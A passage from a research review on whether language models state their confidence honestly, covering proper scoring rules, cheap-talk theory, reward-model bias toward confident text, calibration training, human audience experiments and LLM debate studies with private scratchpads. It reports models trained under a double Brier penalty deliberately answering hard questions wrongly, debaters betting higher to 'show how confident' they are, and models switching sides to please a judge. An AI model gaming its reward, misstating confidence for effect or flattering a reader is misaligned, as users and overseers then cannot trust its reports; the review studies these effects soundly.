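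The Brier score, which grades a stated confidence, can be built from threshold grading, which grades a decision to answer or decline. A stated confidence of c can be treated as a decision to answer in every quiz whose threshold t is below c and decline in the others. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that when the scores from these quizzes are added up over all thresholds, the honest number is the best report, provided every threshold gets some weight. If the weight is 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds, the total is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which equals one point for being right minus the Brier penalty.

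### Staking fictional money

Stakes can also reveal a model's confidence without anyone asking it for a probability. In a pilot study, Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had six models answer 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three other models (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) then predicted which of the six would get each question right. In the control condition they only answered yes or no. In the betting condition they started with one million units of an invented currency and also staked between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction. They won the stake if the prediction was correct and lost it otherwise, and Todasco prompted them to maximise their final balance. The table covers the 5,400 predictions in the betting condition.

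| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The predictors clearly had some sense of which bets were safe. Their stakes can show which predictions they were most confident in, but not necessarily how confident they were. At even odds, a predictor with confidence p expects to win 2p − 1 for every coin it stakes. If it cares only about its expected balance, it should stake the maximum on its surest predictions until the money runs out, whether those are 70% or 99% likely to be right.

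Timing may also explain some of the pattern. Predictors could place large bets more easily late in the game, when they also had more information about the models they were betting on. The average balance had grown to 4.3 million by the start of the fourth and final round, and accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last.

Betting had no clear effect on accuracy, which was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without (p = 0.089). A predictor that always bet on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time. The predictors saw only short descriptions of the models, without names, and had to learn which ones were strong from each round's results.

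The betting condition changed the stakes, the goal and the form of the answer. It did not add an audience, since neither condition introduced an opponent or a user who would see the bets. The control condition produced no measure of confidence, so the pilot can't show whether stakes raise or lower a model's reported confidence.

### When the forecaster cares about the decision

Proper scoring rules are designed for forecasters who care only about their score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, examined what happens when the forecaster also has a stake in what the reader does. In the running example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the town park or a private banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor chooses the hall.

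Suppose the mayor books the hall whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 60%, and the forecaster, who is paid by Brier score, believes the chance is 50%. Reporting 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25, while reporting just above 60% has an expected penalty of about 0.26. The forecaster therefore gains by reporting the higher number if the kickback is worth more than about 0.01 on the same scale.

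The forecaster's loss from exaggerating is the squared distance between her belief and the mayor's threshold. With a kickback worth 0.04, she will therefore report just over 60% whenever she believes the chance is between 40% and 60%. Below 40%, she would lose more by exaggerating than she would gain from the kickback, and above 60%, an honest report already earns it.

This predicts that showing the number to a reader will change it only if the reader can do something that affects the model's aim. The change should occur mostly when the model's honest confidence is just below the level at which the reader would act. If the reader can do nothing, a strategic forecaster has no more reason to inflate its confidence in public than in private, so an experiment that finds no difference doesn't show that its reports are sincere.

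Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster so that the payment plus the private benefit equals a proper score. The mayor would deduct 0.04 from the forecaster's pay whenever the ceremony moved to the hall. To do this, the mayor has to know how much the kickback is worth. Boutilier shows that if the mayor knows this only roughly, no payment can guarantee an honest report, but the mayor can still limit how much the forecaster would gain from lying and how bad the resulting decision could be. For a language model, it's hard to say what the equivalent of the kickback would be, let alone put a value on it.

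Often nobody scores the model's reported confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes a repeated delegation game in which the model earns a fee whenever the user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. If the user does the task herself, she never finds out whether the model would have succeeded, so she can't score its report.

### Messages that nobody scores

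Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it carries no penalty, whether it is true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard model in 1982, in which an informed sender messages a receiver who has to act. As Arghal and colleagues summarise the result, the message carries less information as the interests of the two diverge, until it carries none.

For example, suppose the mayor stops scoring forecasts, and each day the chance of rain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The mayor still wants to use the hall only when the chance of rain is above 60%. The forecaster would rather not empty the park on a dry day, but because of the kickback she prefers the hall once the chance passes 40%.

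Whenever her belief is above 40%, she will now say whatever gets the ceremony moved, and "95%" does this as well as "61%". The mayor can therefore infer from a high forecast only that the chance is above 40%. The average over that range is 70%, so booking the hall is still the right response. The forecast is now effectively one of two messages rather than a percentage, and on a fifth of days the ceremony moves indoors when the mayor would have kept it in the park had the true chance been known.

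If a larger kickback makes the forecaster prefer the hall whenever the chance is above 10%, a high forecast tells the mayor only that the chance is above 10%. Above that cut-off, the chance averages 55%, which is too low for the mayor, who then ignores the forecasts. That leaves the forecaster with no reason to prefer one forecast to another. Communication breaks down whenever her cut-off is below 20%, because the average chance above it is then less than 60%.

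A forecaster who believed the chance was 80% would still have said 80% under the Brier score with a kickback of 0.04. If her forecasts aren't scored, the exact figure means nothing, even on days when she and the mayor want the same decision.

A model that tells a user "I'm 90% sure" is usually closer to cheap talk, since nobody in the conversation scores the number. The number can still be informative. Cheap-talk theory assumes a sender who picks each message for its effect, but a model might report its belief because training made that a habit, so what training rewards matters a great deal.

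### Reward models as readers

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident text, this training encourages the language model to overstate its confidence.

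Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models of the time favoured responses that stated high confidence. They took a response, attached a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to another, and had reward models compare the two. The models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether people had originally preferred or rejected the response. Language models also gave higher confidence scores after training with reward models than before, with most of their scores near the top of the scale.

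The preference for high confidence may reflect a bias against doubt more than a bias towards certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human preference data also showed a bias against hedging, but none in favour of added certainty. Leng and colleagues compared high confidence numbers with low ones, so their result fits either explanation.

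They tried two ways of correcting the bias:

- They retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones.
- They left the reward model alone and scored each response with its confidence removed. They then added a bonus for high confidence if the response scored above the recent average, and a penalty if it scored below.

Both methods consistently reduced calibration error compared with standard RLHF across six sets of questions. On one set, of school mathematics problems, the first method cut the error by 6.44 points for Llama 3 8B and raised accuracy slightly. But when another group, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), later tested both methods on trivia in *Rewarding Doubt*, they measured calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the 0.35 of an ordinary Llama 3 model.

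Reward models are still biased against expressed uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty, though a correction reduced the bias in every model tested. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a similar fix, adding a calibration term to an RLHF reward, can reward a model for appearing calibrated instead of being calibrated. This would be less of a concern in practice if raters preferred calibrated answers on average.

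A reward model is a kind of audience, since it reads the stated confidence and its score shapes what the language model learns. But training against it needn't produce an audience effect. The reward model reads every response in training, so the simplest thing for the language model to learn is to sound sure all the time, even when told its answer is private. Its stated confidence would depend on who is reading only if it also detected signs that a grader is present, which the reward-seeking experiments discussed under graders and monitors examine.

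Some evidence suggests that training makes confidence depend on roles in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents it as the user's. Their comparison changes who appears to have written the answer but not who reads it.

### Training on a proper score

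When questions have checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with an answer key. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that one should expect overconfidence as a result.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the usual reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model got 63.0% right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer and got 63% right would have the same scores.

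They then used a reward of one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. The calibration error fell to 0.03 and the AUROC rose to 0.69, while accuracy was nearly the same at 62.1%. In mathematics the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. This is better than Wang and colleagues' result with a Brier-based reward, which improved calibration error but not the AUROC.

The extra point for a correct answer is essential. A forecaster who reports honestly expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. A model rewarded only by the Brier score can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way, its accuracy fell to almost zero. The same happened with the logarithmic score described below.

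With the extra point, the expected reward for an honest report is p − p(1 − p), or p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so a better answer always has a higher expected reward. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and one half. A model then gains by deliberately answering difficult questions wrongly. In the experiment, accuracy on the hardest group of questions with missing paragraphs was 9.6% under double weighting, against 21.0% under the plain correctness reward. The models trained with double weighting kept their confidence accurate by giving worse answers, which is a good reason for studies of audiences to hold the answer fixed and compare only the reported confidence.

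Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this in training. Their model, Llama 3 8B, wrote an answer and then gave its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and the reward applied only to the confidence. They used the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which gives log(r) if the answer is right and log(1 − r) if it is wrong, where r is the confidence expressed as a probability. It penalizes near-certain errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. They trained the model on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and also tested it on medical (MedQA) and common-sense (CommonsenseQA) questions.

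| Test questions | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| MedQA | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

The model's reported confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones on all three sets, but it was as far off as before on the common-sense questions. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%.

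Even among proper rules, the choice affects what a model ends up reporting. Tan and colleagues compared several rules that all give the best expected score for reporting true confidence, but penalize small overstatements and understatements unequally. If a rule gives a smaller penalty for overstating by ten points than for understating by ten, a model that hasn't learned to be exact will tend to overstate. Across three small models, the rules that were more lenient towards overstatement generally left more overconfidence, and the plain correctness reward left the most. A model can therefore inflate its confidence because of how its developers scored it, even if it takes no account of its present reader.

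Researchers are still developing these methods. *RL-ARC* (2026) has a model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. TypeSafe trains its decision model Jev with what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but has not published the details. The experiments with published results used models of at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than the ones most people use.

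### An untested change of reader

No published test seems to show whether calibration learned this way holds when the audience changes. Bani-Harouni and colleagues varied the questions, the base model and the number of answers per question. Damani and colleagues tested their model on six new sets of questions, and Tan and colleagues varied the reward. All three groups asked the model for its confidence without telling it that an opponent or a customer would see the response.

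The gap matters because a model could learn from this training either to report its belief or to write whatever number scores best in prompts like the ones it was trained on. Both produce the same numbers during training, but they would produce different ones in a prompt where a reader uses the number to make a decision and the model's task is to persuade that reader.

Results on new questions suggest that the learned calibration only partly carries over. The model trained by Damani and colleagues had an average calibration error of 0.21 on the six new sets, compared with 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.46 on the new sets for a model trained with the usual reward. A change of reader might harm calibration less than a change of subject, since the model's knowledge would be the same, but it might harm it more if it introduced an incentive that was absent in training.

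One earlier method, LACIE, did include a reader. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe it as training a speaker model to express confidence in a way that a simulated listener would interpret correctly. Its calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.12. Like the other scores, this one measures how well the confidence matched the facts. It doesn't show what the speaker would do if it were supposed to persuade the listener.

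Two papers give reason to doubt that models will report their confidence honestly under social pressure. In *MIRROR* (2026), models did not adjust their confidence after accurate feedback on their own performance, but did respond to social pressure from an evaluator. *Resist and Update* (2026) tested two small Qwen models with pressure that gave them no legitimate reason to change their answers. The larger model changed its answer in 77% of cases and the smaller one in 91%, while matched changes in style had no effect on either. Neither result comes from a model trained on a proper score, and both concern pressure on the model, not the effect of merely being read.

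## What an audience does to the confidence people state

Economists have varied who will see a person's stated confidence while keeping the task the same. Models trained on proper scores have not yet been tested this way. An audience can change the confidence people state in two ways. In self-presentation, a person reports a different number to make an impression, but her belief stays the same. In self-deception, the belief itself changes. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) defines this as a change in confidence motivated by the consequences of holding the belief rather than by actual performance.

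A job candidate who thinks she has a 50% chance of being the best applicant but tells the interviewer 70% is engaging in self-presentation. If the prospect of the interview has led her to believe 70%, so that she would bet at those odds, she has deceived herself. The interviewer hears 70% in both cases, but only self-presentation counts as a strategic signal, because in self-deception her belief changes too.

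### Reporting to a room

Ewers and Zimmermann (2012), in *Image and Misreporting*, gave 143 people in Bonn a general-knowledge quiz of 20 questions. They then asked each of them whether he or she had done better or worse than the average of 95 other people who had taken it. A correct assessment earned €5. There were three groups:

- The private group typed their assessment into a computer.
- The audience group typed it knowing that they would then have to stand up one by one, give their names and report it to the others in the room.
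- The feedback group did the same, but knew that the experimenter would then announce whether each assessment was correct.

In private, 48% of people reported that they were better than average. The share was 68% with an audience and 56% with an audience that would learn the truth. The differences were largest among people who had done badly.

| Correct answers | Private | Audience | Audience that learns the truth |
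|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 13 | 27% | 57% | 10% |
| 13 to 15 | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| More than 15 | 69% | 72% | 93% |

Exaggerating cost these people money. Someone who thinks she has a 40% chance of being above average expects €3 from reporting "worse" and €2 from reporting "better", so reporting "better" to impress the listeners costs her €1. If she puts the chance at 10%, it costs her €4. Ewers and Zimmermann model this as a trade-off between the prize and the listeners' opinion of the speaker's ability. In their model, the poor performers who care most about their image exaggerate. If all poor performers did, the claim would carry no information and would impress nobody. Listeners in the experiment did discount the claim: 56% of the audience group thought that the others had overstated their performance, compared with 26% of the private group.

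Listeners can reward confidence. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite 2012 experiments by Anderson and colleagues in which overconfident people enjoyed higher status in groups. In those experiments, people primed to want status rated their own abilities more highly.

The Bonn result is not very strong statistically. The 20-point difference between private and audience reports comes from 95 people and has a p-value of 0.06 in a simple test, although it is significant at the 5% level in regressions. Splitting each group by score leaves few people in each cell. The experiment also can't separate self-presentation from self-deception, because nobody in the audience group also reported privately.

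### A rival who can act on the number

In *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior* (Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven, 2013), the person reading a stated confidence had to make a decision, not just form an opinion. The 464 participants in Amsterdam, mostly students, solved puzzles from an intelligence test in groups of four. Each then estimated, as a percentage, their chance of being in the top two of their group, and earned up to €10 for accuracy under a quadratic rule equivalent to the Brier score. The researchers paired each "sender" with a "receiver" for a contest in which the higher test score won.

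In the baseline condition, nobody saw anyone else's number. In the social condition, the receiver saw the sender's number but had to compete. In the other two conditions, the receiver saw it and could then compete or withdraw for a fixed payment. The payoffs made senders want the receiver to withdraw in one of these conditions (deterrence) and to compete in the other, which the journal version, *Self-confidence and strategic behavior* (2018), calls luring.

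| Condition | Receiver sees the number | Receiver can withdraw | Better for the sender if the receiver | Average among male senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | – | 65% |
| Social | Yes | No | – | 68% |
| Deterrence | Yes | Yes | Stays out | 73% |
| Luring | Yes | Yes | Enters | 53% |

The first two rows differ only in visibility, and the three-point difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The social condition had only 68 participants, half of them senders, and the reader was anonymous, so a small effect of being seen is still possible.

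Male senders reported higher confidence when it could deter a rival and lower confidence when it could lure one. Female senders' reports did not change significantly in the deterrence condition, but they also fell in the luring condition, to an average of 51% compared with about 60% in the baseline. Senders shifted their reports in the direction that was rewarded, which suggests strategy more than imitation.

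The accuracy payment did little to prevent this. Overstating confidence by eight points costs an expected €0.06 under the quadratic rule, while getting an equally good rival to withdraw turns an even chance of €10 into a certain €10, an expected gain of €5. Receivers responded to the confidence that senders stated. When withdrawing paid €5.50 in the deterrence condition, 23 of the 25 receivers whose own confidence was at least as high as the sender's entered the contest, compared with four of the 23 whose confidence was lower.

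One result doesn't fit a purely strategic account. Male receivers in the deterrence condition averaged 76%, higher than the senders' average, although they knew that nobody would see their numbers. Charness and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit from everyday competition, where sounding sure often helps. Luring a rival is less common in everyday life, and in the luring condition only the senders changed their reports, while male receivers stayed at 65%.

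A competitive setting can raise stated confidence even when no one will read it. An experiment on models that compared a public contest with a private quiz would therefore combine the effect of competition with any effect of the audience.

### A reader who will learn the truth

An exaggerated claim is less attractive if the reader can check it. In the Bonn experiment, the overall share of "better than average" reports fell back close to the private level when participants expected an announcement. The journal version by Ewers and Zimmermann (2015) finds significantly higher reports with an ordinary audience than with one that learns the truth. High scorers, however, claimed to be above average more often than in private, perhaps because they expected the announcement to prove them right.

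A larger experiment found a shift towards modesty. Alamaa (2025), in *The Social Aspects of Job Competitions*, had 575 people in Bologna decode numbers into letters and then guess their rank out of 18. An observer who could not reward or punish them learned everyone's true rank and, in one condition, also saw each person's best guess. Participants whose guesses were hidden from the observer placed themselves almost three ranks too high on average. Guesses the observer would see were about 1.6 ranks more modest, and the shift was similar for men and women. Expecting to learn their accuracy privately had no significant effect.

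A software error forced Alamaa to rerun all the sessions for the condition with the observed guess in July and September 2024. This weakens the comparison, because participants in that condition may differ from the others in ways that random assignment would normally rule out.

The observer would have learned the true rank anyway, so a high guess could only show how well a participant knew her own ability, not make her seem more able. Men may also lower their stated confidence to seem likeable when others can see how overconfident they are, according to a 2015 study by Thoma that Schwardmann and van der Weele cite.

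Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone "accountability". In a 1987 experiment, Philip Tetlock and Jae Il Kim asked people to predict how strangers had answered items on a personality test. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. Those who found out only after seeing the evidence did not improve in this way. This suggests that accountability changed how people thought about the evidence, not just how they presented their conclusions. With language models, too, it may matter whether a prompt mentions the reader before or after the answer.

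### Whether the belief changes too

To test whether people come to believe their own exaggerations, Schwardmann and van der Weele measured belief in private after telling some participants about an audience. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they would later meet "employers" face to face and could earn €15 by convincing one that they were in the top two of their group of four. The other half did not yet know about the interviews. Before any interview took place, everyone confidentially estimated their probability of being in the top two.

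The payment for this probability rewarded honesty. Participants named the odds at which they would be equally happy with a lottery ticket or a bet on their own result. The computer then drew a ticket at random. If the ticket's odds were better than the odds they had named, they got the ticket. Otherwise, they got the bet. Someone who overstated her confidence could therefore end up with the bet when the ticket would have been better.

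Contestants averaged 62.0% and the others 57.8%, when the true average was 50%. In a second experiment, with 400 people, the averages were 60.8% and 54.4%. Expecting to have to persuade someone thus raised confidence even in reports no employer would see.

It is unclear how much of this is a change in belief, because the incentive for accuracy was weak. The prize was €3, and if every ticket was equally likely, overstating by four points would cost a quarter of a cent on average. Contestants might have raised their private numbers to appear consistent to the experimenters, who would see both those and the spoken ones. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for this by looking at people who later repeated their interview claim in a confidential report, and found no significantly larger effect among them.

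*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) provides better evidence, using larger prizes. It surveyed 473 competitive debaters after organisers had randomly assigned them to argue for or against a motion. Even before the debate began, the two sides differed by about seven points in how likely they thought facts favouring the motion were to be true. At two of the tournaments, the researchers varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50 and found no evidence that the larger prize reduced this gap. The experiment tested the effect of arguing a case, not of being watched, but it makes it harder to dismiss such shifts as things people say without meaning them when little money is at stake.

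Self-deception and self-presentation can occur in the same person. When the Munich contestants met the employers, each stated in one sentence their percentage chance of being in the top two. Most gave a higher number than they had just reported in private, and the private reports were already too high on average.

Contestants' private confidence also affected how well they persuaded employers. Before the interviews, the researchers gave each contestant a hint about the result that was correct three times out of four. Because the errors in these hints were random, the researchers could estimate the effect of confidence separately from that of ability. In the sessions where employers had no training in detecting lies, a one-point rise in private confidence raised an employer's estimate of the contestant's chances by 0.32 points. Most of this effect, 0.29 points, remained after the researchers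 accounted for the number the contestant had spoken, so employers were apparently also responding to faces, voices or posture.

Alamaa's experiment provides tentative evidence that beliefs can also move downwards. Participants spread 19 tokens over the ranks they thought possible, and the observer saw only the rank with the most tokens. Participants who only wanted to look modest could have lowered that rank and left the others alone. But the best and worst of the other ranks they chose also moved down, by 0.78 and 1.19 places. Alamaa interprets this as a change in confidence, but participants may have just placed their remaining tokens around the visible guess for convenience.

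### From people to language models

Judging from these experiments, an audience could either raise or lower the confidence a model reports. People claimed more confidence when they could impress listeners or deter a rival, and less when a low number would attract a rival or, in Bologna, when an observer would see how far off they were. A researcher who averaged over such cases could find no effect even if the audience mattered in every one.

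The human results also help interpret the lack of a difference between private and public confidence in Prasad and Nguyen's debates. The opponent could not withdraw from the debate, so comparing private with public confidence resembles comparing the baseline and social conditions in the Amsterdam experiment, where people showed no clear difference either. Other participants in that experiment did change their reports when the rival had a choice to make.

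Language models might acquire these habits from the human writing they learn from. The best-known evidence that they have acquired something similar comes from personality tests. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha and colleagues gave models a standard personality questionnaire and varied how many questions appeared in one prompt. With more questions, a model could more easily infer that its personality was being assessed, and its answers moved towards traits people tend to approve of, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. People show a similar tendency when they fill in questionnaires, called social desirability bias.

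The shift was large, with GPT-4's scores moving by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. The effect persisted when the questions were reordered or reworded. Reversing the meaning of every item reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, so a general tendency to agree can't explain all of it. All the models tested, including Claude 3 and Llama 3, are now several generations old, and the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

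The finding makes an audience effect on confidence more plausible, but it isn't direct evidence of one. Salecha and colleagues changed the number of questions, not the reader. A longer questionnaire gives a model more clues that it is taking a test, but also more text to be consistent with. And while a stated probability can be checked against results, a personality item such as "I am the life of the party" has no correct answer for a language model, so the shift can't be scored as a gain or loss in accuracy.

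It is also unclear which level of confidence a model would treat as desirable. Low neuroticism is almost always the more flattering answer on a personality test, but high confidence can look like competence or arrogance, and developers may train a model both to be helpful and to admit uncertainty. A model with a strong social desirability bias could therefore report higher confidence to one reader and lower confidence to another.

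The case for self-deception in models is weaker than the case for self-presentation. Self-deception helped the Munich contestants partly through their manner, and a text chatbot has no face or voice to control. Text may still reveal some of a writer's confidence. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance more, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. Schwardmann and colleagues list an experiment by the same group that used written persuasion. Its effect on belief was 0.11 standard deviations, about a third of the 0.31 they calculate for spoken persuasion.

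A model that imitates human writing could also learn how people state confidence in public without learning how they state it in private. Most of the human writing available for training was meant for a reader. Confidential estimates like those in Munich and Amsterdam are rare in it, and it is even rarer to find one alongside a public claim by the same person about the same thing. A model trained on this material may therefore sound as sure in a scratchpad labelled private as it does in public.

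## Opponents who can see the number

Prasad and Nguyen's debates provide the most direct comparison so far of the confidence a model reports when its opponent can and can't see the number. The averages were almost the same. How far to trust that result depends on the size of the experiment, the debaters' incentives, and an inconsistency in the paper that could reverse the finding.

### Four sets of debates

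The study dates from May 2025 and used ten models from early that year. It had four conditions, with 60 debates in each. Every debate had three rounds, and both debaters stated their chance of winning after each round. Different models debated each other in one condition, and each model debated a copy of itself in the other three.

| Opponent | Opponent sees the number | Average after the opening | Average after the last round |
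|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | No | 72.9% | 83% |
| A copy | No | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, with the debater told that its chance is exactly 50% | No | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| A copy | Yes | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' chances of winning average 50%, even when one debater is much stronger. In 37 of the 60 debates between different models (61.7%), both sides claimed a chance of 75% or more at the same time. Human debaters overrate themselves too. Prasad and Nguyen report that they put their chance of winning at 65% on average, about where the models started when they debated copies of themselves.

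The second and fourth rows compare private and public confidence. Besides the averages, the share of debates in which both sides were very confident was nearly identical, at 35.0% in private (21 of 60) and 33.3% in public (20 of 60).

Confidence also rose by about 11 points during the debate in both conditions. Even debaters who were told that their chance of winning was 50%, and who mostly started from that figure, rose to 57.1% in private. Arguing a case may be enough to raise a model's confidence in it, as it seems to be for human debaters who are randomly assigned a side.

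The debaters' opening confidence reports are the cleaner test of visibility. By the later rounds, the public debaters had also seen their opponent's confidence, which could raise or lower their own, so a change in those rounds could come from that or from knowing that their opponent could see theirs.

The opening averages differ by 0.58 points. If the two sets of debates are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of visibility on average confidence runs from an increase of roughly 3.4 points to a decrease of roughly 4.6. Men in the Amsterdam experiment reported about eight points more when a high number could scare off a rival, and an average effect that large is outside the interval. The interval does include a three-point effect, which was the difference in Amsterdam between a number that nobody saw and one that a rival saw but could not act on.

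The same ten models argued the same six motions in both conditions, so pairing the debates in the analysis would remove the differences between models and probably give a narrower interval. Pairing would not help if some models raised their reported confidence in public and others lowered it, because those changes could cancel out in the average. Six debates per model in each condition are very likely too few to tell such models apart.

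### What the public debaters were told

The paper describes the public condition inconsistently. Its tables indicate that debaters were not told their chance of winning was 50%, but the prompt for that condition in an appendix includes this statement.

If the label is right, the public debates should be compared with the private debates in the second row, and visibility had no measurable effect. If the printed prompt is right, they should be compared with the debates in the third row, where debaters also knew their chance was 50%. The public debaters' confidence started at 63.5%, against 50.0% in the third row, and ended at 74.2%, against 57.1%. Visibility would then have added 13.5 points at the start and 17.1 at the end, a larger shift than any average change in the Amsterdam experiment.

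The label is more likely to be right, because the public results match those of the uninformed private debaters on three measures: confidence after the opening, confidence after the last round, and the number of debates where both sides were very confident. If the public debaters had been told 50%, the effect of being seen would have had to cancel the effect of that information almost exactly on all three.

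Prasad and Nguyen posted three versions of the paper between 25 May and 9 June 2025 and changed the label of the public condition between versions, so the printed prompt may be left over from an earlier description. Their code is public, and the prompt it sends to the debaters would be better evidence than an argument from coincidence. Until someone confirms which prompt the debaters received, the finding of no difference is only probable.

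### What the bets would have paid

The debaters gave their confidence as a bet from 0 to 100. Another appendix describes how such bets would pay: the winner gains both bets and the loser loses its own. Suppose a debater believes it has a chance p of winning, bets b, and faces an opponent who bets o. Its expected gain is

p(b + o) − (1 − p)b = (2p − 1)b + p·o.

The debater controls only its bet, b. If p is above one half, every extra unit it bets raises its expected gain, so it should bet 100. If p is below one half, it should bet nothing. At exactly one half, the size of its bet doesn't affect its expected gain. The table shows the expected gain against an opponent who bets 60.

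| Own bet | Believes its chance is 40% | Believes its chance is 50% | Believes its chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| 50 | 14 | 30 | 46 |
| 100 | 4 | 30 | 56 |

This is not a proper scoring rule. A debater maximising its expected gain has no reason to bet 60 just because it believes its chance of winning is 60%. A debater that correctly saw its chance against a copy as 50% could bet any amount without changing its expected gain, so a bet of 64 doesn't show overconfidence under this rule. The best bet also depends on how the rule is read. If the winner collects only the pot, which includes its own stake, its net gain is o. The expected gain is then p·o − (1 − p)b, and the best bet is zero for any debater that isn't certain to win.

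Whether this affected the results depends on whether the debaters knew the rule. Their bets in the 60s and 70s suggest that they did not act on it, since the rule gave them no reason to prefer those numbers to 0 or 100. The bets read more naturally as ordinary statements of confidence. If so, they can still reveal overconfidence, but no payment for accuracy gave the debaters a reason to report their confidence honestly.

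The rule would also give a strategic debater a reason to look weak. Its expected gain includes p·o, so at even odds every extra unit the opponent bets is worth half a unit. Reporting a low number after the opening carries no penalty and might lead the opponent to bet more in the next round. A debater whose only aim was to win the debate might prefer to look strong, if a high number could unsettle the opponent. Because these two aims favor opposite reports, we can't say whether a report serves the model's aim without knowing which aim it has.

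### Bets that differ from the scratchpad

Prasad and Nguyen nevertheless see signs of strategic adjustment in the private scratchpads, where the debaters explained their bets. Some scratchpads implied a different level of confidence from the bet that followed. In one of the two that the paper quotes, the debater decides to bet higher to "show how confident I am".

In that remark, the model treats the number as a message to someone. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a model can produce this kind of reasoning, and an average would not reveal it if it were rare. But a model could write such a sentence because it is choosing a number for its effect, or because people write such sentences before placing a bold bet. Each condition produced up to 360 bets (60 debates, two debaters and three rounds), and two quotations don't show how often either happened.

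When a scratchpad contained a number, the bet differed from it in 20.4% of public cases (about 30 of 147) and 17.6% of private ones (about 32 of 182). If the differences were mostly bluffs, they should be much more common in public, because in private there is nobody to deceive. The gap between the two rates is not statistically significant at the 5% level, since a two-proportion test gives a z of about 0.65 and the threshold is about 1.96.

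Over all cases, including scratchpads that gave no number, the bet agreed with the reasoning 86.2% of the time in public and 86.1% in private. But there are too few scratchpads with numbers to rule out a real difference among them. By the same calculation, their true rate of agreement could be as much as 11 points higher in public than in private, or 6 points lower.

When no opponent could see the bet or the scratchpad, 17.6% of bets still differed from the number in the scratchpad. This private rate is a useful baseline for anyone who wants to treat a gap between reasoning and report as a sign of strategy. Models may round the number, revise it between the reasoning and the answer, or write reasoning that had little to do with it. Prasad and Nguyen raise this last possibility when they caution that written reasoning may not be faithful.

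### Debaters who adapt to a judge

The models' indifference to being seen is more surprising because debaters do respond to their audience. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) measured which side of a question each model favoured, then let it choose which side to defend. When some models read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their own, they often switched to defending the other side. They rarely switched when the prompt didn't mention the judge's views.

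The models switched in both debates and "consultancy", where a single model argues to a judge without an opponent. The GPT models switched more often in debates. The experiment shows that models can adjust what they argue to suit a reader, at least when the prompt makes clear what would please that reader. It doesn't measure how an audience affects the confidence models report, because it varied the judge's opinions and not who could see a confidence number.

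Debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's public condition were told that their opponent would see their confidence, but they would have had to work out for themselves what the opponent might do about it.

### Partners who share their confidence

Developers sometimes have several copies of a model debate a question to reach a better joint answer. Here too, the copies can see each other's confidence, but they have nothing to gain from misleading one another.

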